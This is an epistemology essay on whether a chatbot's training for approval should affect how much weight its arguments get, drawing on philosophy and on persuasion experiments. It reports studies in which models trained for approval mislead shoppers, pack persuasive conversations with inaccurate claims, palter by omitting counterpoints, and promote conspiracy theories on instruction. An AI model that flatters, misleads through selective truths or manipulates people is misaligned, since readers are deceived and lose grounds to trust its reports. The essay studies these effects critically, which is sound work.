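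Boudry's examples support a weaker conclusion than that. The people at the séance had one piece of evidence, the moving cup, and their muscle movements explain it without ghosts. In the primes example, the evidence is a proof, and no discovery about the believer could explain it away. This distinction looks principled, and Boudry relies on it when he makes an exception for independent justification. He is right, though, that few everyday beliefs come with anything like a proof.

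In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky distinguishes what originally caused a belief from everything now known for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since gathered so much evidence for it that the dream no longer matters. Where no such evidence exists, Yudkowsky thinks people should pay attention to sources, and he endorses Hal Finney's suggestion to call this the "genetic heuristic".

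He also warns that people tend to keep beliefs after the source has been discredited, because they find support for them everywhere. So it is very suspicious when someone stops trusting a source and then finds that all its ideas were right anyway. This warning applies well to people who use chatbots a lot. Suppose someone has taken fifty pieces of advice from a chatbot, learns that it flatters its users, reviews all fifty and finds nothing wrong. The advice may all have been good, but it is more likely that they have been thinking up reasons for what they already believed.

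### Three conclusions from "it was trained to say this"

Someone who learns that training explains a model's reply might conclude that its claim is false, that its argument is unsound, or that the reader has no reason to believe the claim. Some of these inferences are much better than others.

It is nearly always a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because a model was trained to make it. Klement describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would reject any other. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as losing campaign funds over it wouldn't make it right. Likewise, people's approval of a claim during a model's training doesn't make the claim false. The exception would be a source that is reliably wrong, such as Srinivasan's imaginary deity who knows everything and always lies.

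It is also a fallacy to conclude that an argument is unsound because a model was trained to give it. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and its origin normally affects neither. The same training could lead a model to give both a bad argument that 2,047 is prime because it continues a pattern and a proof that it isn't prime, so a reader can't tell from the training alone which kind of argument they are reading.

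An argument's origin can still indicate how likely it is to be sound before anyone checks it. If 30% of a model's arguments about tax have contained a serious error, a reader should expect about a 30% chance of one in the next. That estimate is reasonable until the reader has confirmed every line, after which it no longer applies to that argument. A model's training also matters when an argument has a premise about the model itself. If a model outputs "I have no stake in pleasing you, so my assessment is impartial", the way its developer trained it bears directly on whether the premise is true.

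The remaining inference, that the reader has no reason to believe the claim, may be correct about someone who took the model's word that 2,047 is not prime, but it is wrong about someone who multiplied the factors. The calculation gives that person a reason to believe the claim, which the debunker has ignored.

It can be hard to tell which of these two people a reader resembles. Srinivasan imagines a critic who dismisses her feminist commitments as a product of leftist indoctrination. She would answer that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught, and that her beliefs rest on reflection about women's experiences. She argues that there is no neutral way to choose between these descriptions of how she formed her beliefs, because each side's choice depends on whether it already thinks the beliefs are well founded. A reader persuaded by a model's argument can end up in the same dispute.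 The reader says they worked through the reasons, the critic says the reader gave in to the kind of text that training had selected for its persuasiveness, and both descriptions may be accurate.

In arithmetic, we can test whether a reader is checking the claim by multiplying. We can give them a false factorisation, such as 23 × 91 = 2,047, and if they reject it, they are relying on multiplication. A similar experiment on arguments about rent control would require the reader and the critic to agree on which arguments are bad, and they may not.

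### The case for keeping the arguments

In May 1784 a guest at a London party said that he disregarded the arguments of lawyers who appeared before the House of Commons, because they were paid to speak. *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, by Boswell, records Johnson's answer: "Nay, Sir, argument is argument." Johnson said that one might disregard testimony on learning that someone had bought it, but that one must still consider a good argument. Crediting the comparison to Francis Bacon, he likened testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which "has equal force though shot by a child".

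Johnson's lawyers are a good analogy for language models because they don't have to believe what they say and are paid to persuade people. Yet Johnson proposed to consider their arguments while disregarding their testimony entirely.

Facts about a model's training undercut its testimony because a reader who accepts the testimony is relying on the model. When a reader checks an argument instead, the belief rests on the premises, the steps from them to the conclusion, and the reader's own competence. The belief doesn't depend on the model's reliability, so debunking that reliability leaves the reader's grounds intact. The factors of 2,047 would prove that it is composite even if the reader had found them on a scrap of paper.

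Landes and colleagues offer an account of what the model contributes, if not authority. They use the term "enabler" for a speaker who prompts someone to learn in this way. The enabler may have done most of the hard work by finding the idea or the evidence, but the insight depends on the learner's own abilities. This explains how Sonja could learn from a joke about her statistics, and why an insincere or ignorant source can still be useful.

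In one of their examples, an investor can either tell a business partner that an investment is heading for bankruptcy or show the partner an incriminating balance sheet with a knowing look. A partner who reads the balance sheet can draw the conclusion without relying on the investor's judgment, but still relies on whoever prepared the accounts. If the investor had made up the figures, the partner could reason flawlessly and still reach a false conclusion.

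So the defence is very strong for arguments that a reader can check completely. For other arguments, its strength depends on what the reader's check leaves out, and we can express this dependence exactly using probability theory.

### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

The standard popular treatment is *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky 2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is reasonable to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good, full technical cases and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage. Screening off a fact means making it irrelevant in this way.

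Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and whenever it is running there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Nothing else makes the sidewalk slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because the night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

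He thinks that arguments and experts are connected in a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. A reader who has the arguments no longer needs the sign. For any source, including a model, this gives

P(conclusion | argument, source) = P(conclusion | argument)

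In words, once the reader knows the argument, learning where it came from does not change how probable the conclusion is.

This equation holds only when the reader's check of the argument is complete, so that nothing relevant to the conclusion still depends on the source. Suppose a homeowner has confirmed every stated point in an argument for refinancing, and that among arguments that pass such a check, 5% of an independent adviser's and 25% of a chatbot's leave out something that makes refinancing a mistake, while the rest give the right advice. The homeowner should then be 95% confident if the argument came from the adviser and 75% confident if the same words came from the chatbot. If the homeowner then reads both loan agreements in full, thinks through their own plans and finds nothing missing, the source no longer affects how confident they should be.

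Yudkowsky acknowledges limits of this kind. A reader who can't follow a technical argument hears only "impressive noises" and must rely on authority again. Good authorities are more likely to know of evidence against a claim, so their silence is a stronger sign that there is none. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take decades to develop. Yudkowsky would still give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. He did once find an error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

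Bias can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* describes a scientist at a drug company who works hard to find out whether a new drug has the one side effect most likely to make it fail. The experiments are careful and the drug passes. But the scientist gave nearly all their attention to that side effect, and the drug may have another that nobody looked for. So even someone who checks the published experiments and finds them sound has a reason to care who ran them.

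Training for approval adds a further complication, which another of Yudkowsky's examples illustrates. If you roll two dice, knowing the number on one doesn't help you predict the other. But if you know that they add up to 7 and see that one shows a 6, you can infer that the other shows a 1. Two independent causes become linked once you know their joint result. Similarly, an argument can convince a reader because its conclusion is true or because its source is good at sounding convincing. For a reader who knows only that the argument is convincing, learning that the source was heavily trained in what people like is a reason to be less confident of the conclusion. So a reader's impression that an argument is good doesn't screen off its source. A completed multiplication, such as 23 × 89 = 2,047, does screen it off, because skill with words can't change the result.

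### Does a text screen off the thinking behind it?

The LessWrong writer TsviBT (2025) makes the most direct attack on the defence, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text matters a great deal, because readers care mainly about the mind that produced the words, and with a language model they are "interact[ing] with nothing". This is a reply to the idea that "text screens off thought", which implies that if two people publish identical texts after different thought processes, the difference can't matter to someone who sees only the text.

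Part of the case concerns reputation and questioning. Most of what people tell each other is difficult to verify, so a community keeps track of whose assertions turn out well. It can also ask speakers what they meant and what they are still unsure of, and trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so their complaints are not independent. Chatbot text offers little help with this sort of tracing, and TsviBT describes it as made of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses". Reynolds argues for a similar view on different grounds, holding that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing".

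All of this explains well why a model's text is poor testimony, but it doesn't discredit every argument a model gives. It doesn't discredit the factors of 2,047, for example. Someone who has multiplied them doesn't need to ask the author what they meant, and the author's reputation doesn't affect the product. TsviBT concedes the underlying point in passing, noting that thinking harder about a text without changing it can't make its propositions truer.

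One of the commenters on the essay drew the same distinction with two more dramatic examples. The first is a 2,000-digit number that is easy to verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The second is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a language model turned out to have produced both, the collection would lose all its value, but the number would still disprove the conjecture.

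A long expert essay is part argument and part testimony. Suppose an engineer who has spent thirty years inspecting dams writes 6,000 words arguing that a town should remove its old dam instead of repairing it. A reader can redo the cost calculations and look up the inspection reports, but can't confirm the engineer's remark that concrete of this age usually fails sooner than inspections suggest, or tell whether the essay omits a contrary study. If a model had generated the same essay word for word, the calculations would be just as good, but the remark about concrete would no longer come from someone who had seen it fail. It might still be right, since the model may have learned it from engineers' writing, but the reader would have to weigh it by how reliable the model is on such matters.

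TsviBT is therefore right about much of the essay but wrong about the factors. When the author changes, the essay loses support only in the parts that the reader was accepting on trust.

The same discussion contains a real example. A LessWrong author had published an essay produced with a Claude model and substantially edited. The commenter picked out two passages that depended on the author's own experience, including one about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. The author then posted the original human draft, which contained both passages verbatim, and the commenter accepted them as honest. The finished essay alone could not have shown that they were, because the words would have been the same if the model had written them.

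Authorship also matters for a more practical reason, since nobody has time to check everything. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) points out that publication in a demanding journal is evidence that an article's reasoning is good. Similarly, a piece that a respected colleague worked to put into words deserves more of a reader's attention than one that a model generated and the colleague merely approved. That seems right as advice about what to read, and it gives an editor with 300 submissions a reason to read the generated ones last, but not a reason to reject a proof after working through it.

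### What the defence needs

These cases suggest three conditions that a reader has to meet before the model's training becomes irrelevant.

The argument's essential premises, those without which the conclusion loses its support, can't rest on the model's word. As the mortgage example showed, these include the unstated assumption that nothing important is missing.

The reader also has to believe the conclusion because of the argument, and seeing a good argument doesn't guarantee that. Landes and colleagues emphasise that deference concerns what sustains a belief even more than what first produced it. A person might read "not prime", believe it at once, and glance at the factors without multiplying them. If they would still believe it after learning that the factors were wrong, they are relying on the model's word. By contrast, someone who first took the model's word might do the multiplication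 later and no longer need to rely on it.

Finally, the reader's check must be able to tell good arguments from the kind of bad ones this training produces. Multiplication will expose any false pair of factors, wherever it came from, but most checks are less reliable. Klement describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem and wonders whether the proof is right. The mathematician is reassured by having usually been right before when accepting a proof after close examination. This reasoning about the origins of a belief is legitimate, but it loses its force if the mathematician was exhausted or under pressure to publish. Readers who trust their ability to spot a bad argument are also relying on a record, probably built on arguments by students, colleagues and newspaper columnists. That record may be a poor guide to arguments from a model whose training penalised the errors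 that raters noticed and rewarded the ones they missed.

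## What in a model's argument still has to be taken on trust?

A model's training is irrelevant to judging its argument only when no essential premise has to be accepted on the model's word. Suppose a 58-year-old asks a chatbot whether to start taking a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and receives the five lines in this table.

| Line of the reply | How the patient can check it |
|---|---|
| 1. Your chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is about 10%. | Look it up, by entering age, blood pressure and cholesterol in a published risk calculator |
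| 2. Statins cut that chance by about a quarter. | Look it up, in a review of the clinical trials |
| 3. So a statin would lower your chance to about 7.5%, and one person in 40 like you would avoid a heart attack or stroke. | Reasoning alone |
| 4. Serious side effects are rare. | Look it up, in the same review or the leaflet in the packet |
| 5. Nothing else about you counts against a statin, so you should take one. | Rests on the model's word |

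Anyone can confirm line 3 from lines 1 and 2, because a quarter of 10 is 2.5, and 2.5 people in 100 is one in 40. Lines 1, 2 and 4 need an outside source. A patient who consults one still relies on testimony, but from the people who ran the trials and built the calculator, and their work doesn't depend on the chatbot's training.

Line 5 is harder to check because the patient can list their own illnesses and medicines but has to know which of them matter. Clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, can raise some statins to dangerous levels in the blood, and a patient who doesn't know this has no reason to mention the prescription. A pharmacist could check this quickly. Line 5 also contains a judgement about whether 2.5 percentage points are worth a daily pill. The patient can make that judgement without help, but may not notice that it has been made for them in the reply.

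### How much one unchecked premise matters

An argument that needs all its premises is at most as likely to be sound as its least certain premise is to be true. Suppose the patient has confirmed the first four lines and thinks there is a 60% chance that nothing else counts against a statin. The argument is then at most 60% likely to be sound, and reading another review of the trials won't raise that figure. Even if the argument is unsound, the advice might still be right for some other reason. Small doubts also add up, since five independent premises that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 59% chance of all being true.

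So the strength of the argument depends on how reliable the model is about the line the patient can't check. It may be very reliable, since pharmacists and doctors have written about drug interactions at length and corrected each other. But training for approval can make a model much less reliable, as *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows with an experiment in a simulated shop. Small Llama models helped shoppers choose among three products, and the shoppers could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the model knew about the cheapest product, in particular whether it had the feature the shopper wanted.

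Before training for approval, one of these models, Llama-3-8b, claimed the product had the feature in 87.5% of the cases where it did and 11.8% of the cases where it didn't. That is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, so a shopper who began at even odds could be 88% confident after hearing the claim. After the training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, so the ratio fell to 1.4 and the same shopper should be only 59% confident. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before the training.

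After this training, a model might argue, "This is the cheapest of the three and it has the feature you asked for, so buy it." The shopper can see that the price is right and the reasoning is sound, but has to trust the model about the feature, and the training has made its claim very weak evidence. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction in an artificial shop, so the 59% figure should not be applied to current chatbots.

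If the risk, the trials and the arithmetic all check out, the patient has only a little reason to trust line 5 as well. Raters could check the same lines the patient can, so training would have corrected the model most on those.

### Twenty claims in one conversation

Five lines is a short argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how language models persuade people, gives a better idea of how many premises a reader may face. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten turns with a model trying to persuade them of it, and then rated the stance again. The researchers compared them with people who'd had no persuasive conversation. They covered 707 issues and randomly assigned the models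 one of eight persuasive strategies.

The most effective strategy, providing facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the bare instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

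Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of these claims with a language model that could search the web. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under the other strategies. In the conditions that an analysis identified as most persuasive, the models moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. They also made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of about six, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

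These models were told to persuade, and ordinary chatbots usually aren't, but one part of the study comes closer to training for approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. With open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods.

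The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. And among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones weren't more persuasive. The researchers took this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in more information. This is only partly reassuring. The false claims weren't much less persuasive than true ones either, so the listeners were not filtering them out.

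A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It compared newer models with expert human persuaders and asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

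The models in that study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. At about one claim every 23 seconds, a person would hardly have time to look each one up.

Later models may make fewer false claims, though. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) gave a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the same instruction to persuade with facts and evidence. It talked with 1,500 UK adults about 60 of the original issues, chosen because people had been relatively easy to persuade on them. This time 95.7% of 12,681 claims were accurate. The two studies used different models and checked claims against the web more than a year apart, so they don't show exactly what changed, but the trade-off between accuracy and persuasion is evidently not fixed.

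Participants who weren't warned about the chatbot moved 12.6 points toward the stance it argued for. In three quarters of the conversations that contained checkable claims, every such claim held up when checked, so a participant who looked them all up would have found nothing wrong.

### When every line is true

The participants may have been right to change their minds, since a good argument should move people. But the researchers chose the chatbot's stance before the conversation began, and a chatbot can defend a stance using only true statements by leaving out those that don't support it.

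Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars, and ten considerations bear on whether this would be good for the town. Five favour closing the street and five count against it. They are independent of each other, and each one shifts the odds by a factor of 2 in its direction. A resident who starts at even odds and reads all ten multiplies by 2 five times, divides by 2 five times and ends at even odds again. A resident who sees only the five in favour gets

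2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

and moves to odds of 32 to 1, or 97% confidence. Both residents have read only true statements.

The second resident has made a mistake about what the evidence is. They have learned that five considerations favour closing the street, but they have also learned that a model chose to show them these five. The ratio they need is

P(this display | closing is good) / P(this display | closing is bad)

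Suppose the model could have found five equally good considerations for either side, and the resident's question made it plain which side they were on. Then the display would have appeared whether or not closing the street was a good idea, so the ratio is 1 and the resident should stay at even odds.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives an example of the same mistake. A biased coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

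The speaker could truthfully say the same sentence under any of three rules, but the probability that the coin favours heads is different under each. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed, each head doubles the odds, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, or 6%. If the speaker wants you to believe that the coin favours heads, and will name any three heads if there are at least three, you have learned only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with the heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with the other, so the odds are 1.4 to 1, or 59%.

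*The Bottom Line*, a companion essay, contrasts two people reporting on which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes and then writes down a conclusion. A clever arguer takes money from one box's owner, writes the conclusion first and fills in reasons above it. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. A chatbot that argues for whichever side the user takes is much like the arguer, except that the user sets the conclusion, often without meaning to.

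### Does this happen outside thought experiments?

The best evidence on omission comes from an experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The researchers also fact-checked the theories and found that about nine in ten were false.

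In one of their studies, with 818 participants, they told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Of the claims it made in favour of conspiracies, 5.9% were plainly false, compared with 22.8% in an earlier study without that instruction. The model still raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points out of 100, compared with 11.9 points in the earlier study. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points.

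Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. Costello and colleagues describe what happened as a gap between "local" truth (whether each claim is true) and "global" truth (whether the conclusion those claims support is true). Someone who checks claims one at a time tests only local truth.

GPT-4o was told to mislead in that experiment, but training for approval can produce paltering without any such instruction. Liang and colleagues found that paltering became much more common in the simulated shop after this training. One of their examples, from a different model, is the statement that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of its high risks. The estimated harm to the shopper from paltering also nearly doubled, and it overtook unverified claims as the most harmful kind of misleading statement they measured. The exact frequencies are somewhat uncertain, because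 another language model labelled the replies, and people who labelled the same replies often disagreed with each other.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on questions with and without a hint about which answer the user or an expert preferred. Writing out its reasoning before answering usually made a model less likely to adopt the hinted answer. But when a model adopted the hint anyway on questions with no fixed answer, its reasoning tended to be one-sided and to leave out trade-offs. A reader could agree with every sentence of such reasoning without noticing what it left out.

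### Weak evidence is still evidence

The calculation about the street assumed that the model could argue equally well for either side, which is often false. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that convincing arguments take work to make, and that many false claims don't have one. If you find it easy to construct convincing arguments for falsehoods, your standard for what counts as convincing may be too low.

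Suppose a model can find five good considerations for 90% of true claims of some kind but only 45% of false ones. Together, the five considerations then have a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as a single one would have had from an impartial source. A resident at even odds should therefore move to 67%, rather than the 97% that five independent considerations from an impartial source would justify.

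The conspiracy experiment supports dkl9 up to a point. Instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a conspiracy, more than twice as much as it raised belief when arguing for one. Some of that gap arose because the model failed to promote the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often presenting accurate facts that led it to argue against the theory. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations where the model would have followed either instruction, the advantage of arguing against the conspiracy shrank to about 3 points. So a truthful arguer is more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but on these subjects the difference was small.

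It is also possible to be too suspicious. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that someone filtered it. People annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already and have heard their own side's best points. They have no reason to suppose the speaker is hiding more of them, so they have to deal with the points the speaker has made. A resident who had already taken into account the five considerations against closing the street should give full weight to the five in favour.

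Filtering does the most harm to someone who is new to a subject and hears only one side. Many chatbot users are in this position, since people often ask about subjects they know little about. A model that agrees with its users makes this worse by supplying considerations for the side they already favour and leaving out the ones they are least likely to have heard.

### Knowing what is missing

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), the economists Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between parties with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information, provided that the parties can prove what they disclose. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition. If the decision maker lacks the sophistication or the information,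 competition isn't generally enough.

A used car sale shows how the claim about the sophisticated decision maker can work. Suppose a buyer knows that every seller has a full service record and wants a high price. A seller with a perfect record will show it. A buyer who sees no record then knows that it isn't perfect, so sellers with nearly perfect records do better to show theirs too. The same reasoning applies to each worse record in turn, until only the seller with the worst record has nothing to gain by showing it. The buyer can therefore treat silence as bad news, and can learn how good the record is from a single self-interested seller.

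This works only because the buyer knows that service records exist. If a chatbot recommends refinancing without mentioning the length of the loan, a homeowner who knows that the length matters will notice, and can assume the worst or ask. Otherwise the argument will look complete, as it does to the patient taking clarithromycin. A second model arguing the other side might help these readers, but Milgrom and Roberts give a reason not to assume that it will be enough.

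Another obstacle is that a model's habits are mostly fixed before a reader can question them, whereas a seller can respond to a sceptical buyer by producing the record. Raters' scepticism during training could have changed those habits. If raters had marked down every recommendation to refinance that left out the length of the loan, the model would probably include it, but they could have done this only if they knew the length was missing.

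### Looking things up, and what it costs

A defender of the model's arguments could reply that readers don't have to take the premises on trust, because they can look them up and search for what the model left out. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, takes roughly this view of the political experiments. He considers them good news because the models changed people's minds by citing evidence and making arguments, as people do. Discussion, journalism and fact-checking have long dealt with spin doctors and politicians who work from the same facts, and Stafford expects them to cope with language models too. He also thinks that if models become unreliable, people will learn to trust them less.

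Much of this seems right, and it applies well to public claims that many people have a reason to check. It is less convincing for one person with a private question, since no journalist will look into a chatbot's advice about your mortgage. People can also learn to distrust an inaccurate model only if they discover its mistakes, and the listeners in the 2026 study mostly didn't.

Checking also takes time. At two minutes per claim, looking up 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take 74 minutes. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that people can't evaluate everything they hear, so they tend to accept a claim unless something about it triggers doubt. Fluent text from a source with no apparent motive may not trigger that doubt.

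A reader can save time by checking a sample of a model's claims. If 30% of the claims are inaccurate, a random sample of five will include at least one inaccurate claim 83% of the time. At the 4.3% rate that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, it would include one only 20% of the time. Sampling is a good way to catch an unreliable source, but it can easily miss the one false premise that an argument depends on, so it is better to start with the premises that would change the conclusion if they were false.

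A reader can't find what a reply left out by checking a sample of its lines. They have to search other material on the subject without knowing what to look for or when to stop. If there are ten considerations and the reader has found seven, they have no way of knowing that three remain.

Telling readers about the filter takes much less work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would defend and its orders to hide its aim. Those participants' views moved 6.3 points, half as far as those of people who saw no notice. A label that only identified the text as AI-generated made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew that. It is hard to tell whether the notice reduced the effect by the right amount. Any movement was too much if the model could have argued equally well for the opposite stance, but the notice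 may have made people too cautious if the evidence favoured the stance.

An ordinary chatbot has no campaign to disclose. A company can announce that it trained its model on people's ratings, but it can't list what that training caused a particular reply to leave out, so the reader still has to find the omissions. A model that gives the factors of 2,047 saves the reader nearly all the effort of factoring it. But a patient who checks a chatbot's answer by looking up the risk and the trials, then asking a pharmacist what else might matter, has done most of what they would have done without the chatbot.

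## Do people weigh a model's reasons or follow its recommendation?

A reader who has seen a good argument may still believe its conclusion only because a chatbot recommended it. Researchers test how often this happens by giving some participants a recommendation with reasons and others the same recommendation alone. If people weigh the reasons, those who receive them should change their minds more.

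### The stranger on the bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, made this comparison with 1,269 people in May 2023. They used a version of the trolley dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge onto the track, which would stop the trolley but kill the stranger. Participants judged whether pushing the stranger was right.

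Participants first read an answer that ChatGPT had given, soon after its release in late 2022, to a question about sacrificing one person to save five. The answer either supported or opposed the sacrifice. The researchers showed some participants the recommendation with ChatGPT's argument and cut the argument for others. They credited the answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor.

| Advisor named | Argument included | Judged the sacrifice right when advised for it | Judged it right when advised against it | Gap |
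|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The gap is roughly a lower bound on the share of people whose judgement depended on which advice they read. It is large in every row, and removing the argument didn't shrink it. The slight increases when it was removed may be due to chance.

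Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing an unpleasant choice accept any advice that gets them out of it and find a justification afterwards. They point out that among people who followed advice with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31) than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor (3.79). They think people were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. It's also possible that people expected less of a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

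The data come from a time when chatbots were new to most people. The researchers included only participants who could correctly identify their advisor and what it had recommended. This was a sensible precaution, but it selected for people who had taken in the recommendation, whether or not they had taken in the argument.

### Selling a laptop to your uncle

Ethan Landes, one of the philosophers who distinguished deference from inspiration, later tested which happens when people read a model's advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas from everyday life. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover that you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The reasons in the selfish advice included that the extra $100 could pay for something useful and that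 your uncle would probably understand. The unselfish advice was about trust and keeping your word. Participants answered on a 100-point scale between the two options.

In a study of 189 people in the UK, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants rated Shields as more reliable, but his name made no detectable difference to their answers.

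Another 490 people tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either helpful or useless. One participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, and it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The researchers then showed each participant advice about the laptop or a used car, which they had prepared earlier but presented as AdviceAI's. People who had seen the useless version changed their answers about as much as people who had seen the helpful one.

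Anyone relying on AdviceAI's word should have relied on it less after the interpretive dance. So the participants may have been judging the argument and disregarding its source, as Johnson recommended. Or they may have been willing to accept any recommendation as long as the text around it looked reasonable.

Landes and colleagues designed their last study, with 663 participants, to distinguish between these explanations. This time AdviceAI was helpful beforehand and always recommended the selfish option. One group read the four sentences of reasons. Another read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma, which made the text about as long as the first group's. The rest read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated at $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

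The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points toward the selfish option, and the good reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted when they registered the study.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb, "this advice seems good enough", and give a recommendation some weight because the model made it, unless something in the text puts them off. The researchers compare this to glancing over model-written code to make sure it isn't obviously broken, without working out whether it is correct.

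If they are right, readers have little protection against the faults that remain after training for approval, since raters would already have marked down anything as absurd as the squirrels. The study didn't include bad arguments that look fine.

### Did the participants already know the reasons?

The finding that good reasons added nothing is uncertain. Answers shifted by an average of 8.4 points across the two groups that read either good reasons or a bare recommendation. The shift was 6.9 points after the bare recommendation, so it must have been about 10 after the good reasons. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points for the difference, so the good reasons may have added nothing or as much as doubled the effect.

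Even the recommendation without reasons came with a neutral retelling, which repeated that the uncle had offered $200 and that the online price was $300. That difference is the main reason for breaking the promise, so participants who weren't given reasons had still just reread it. Similarly, anyone who hears the trolley dilemma learns that five lives are at stake against one, and already knows that killing a stranger is usually wrong before ChatGPT points it out. Someone who has already taken a reason into account shouldn't change their mind on hearing it again, so a careful reader would react to familiar reasons just as these participants did.

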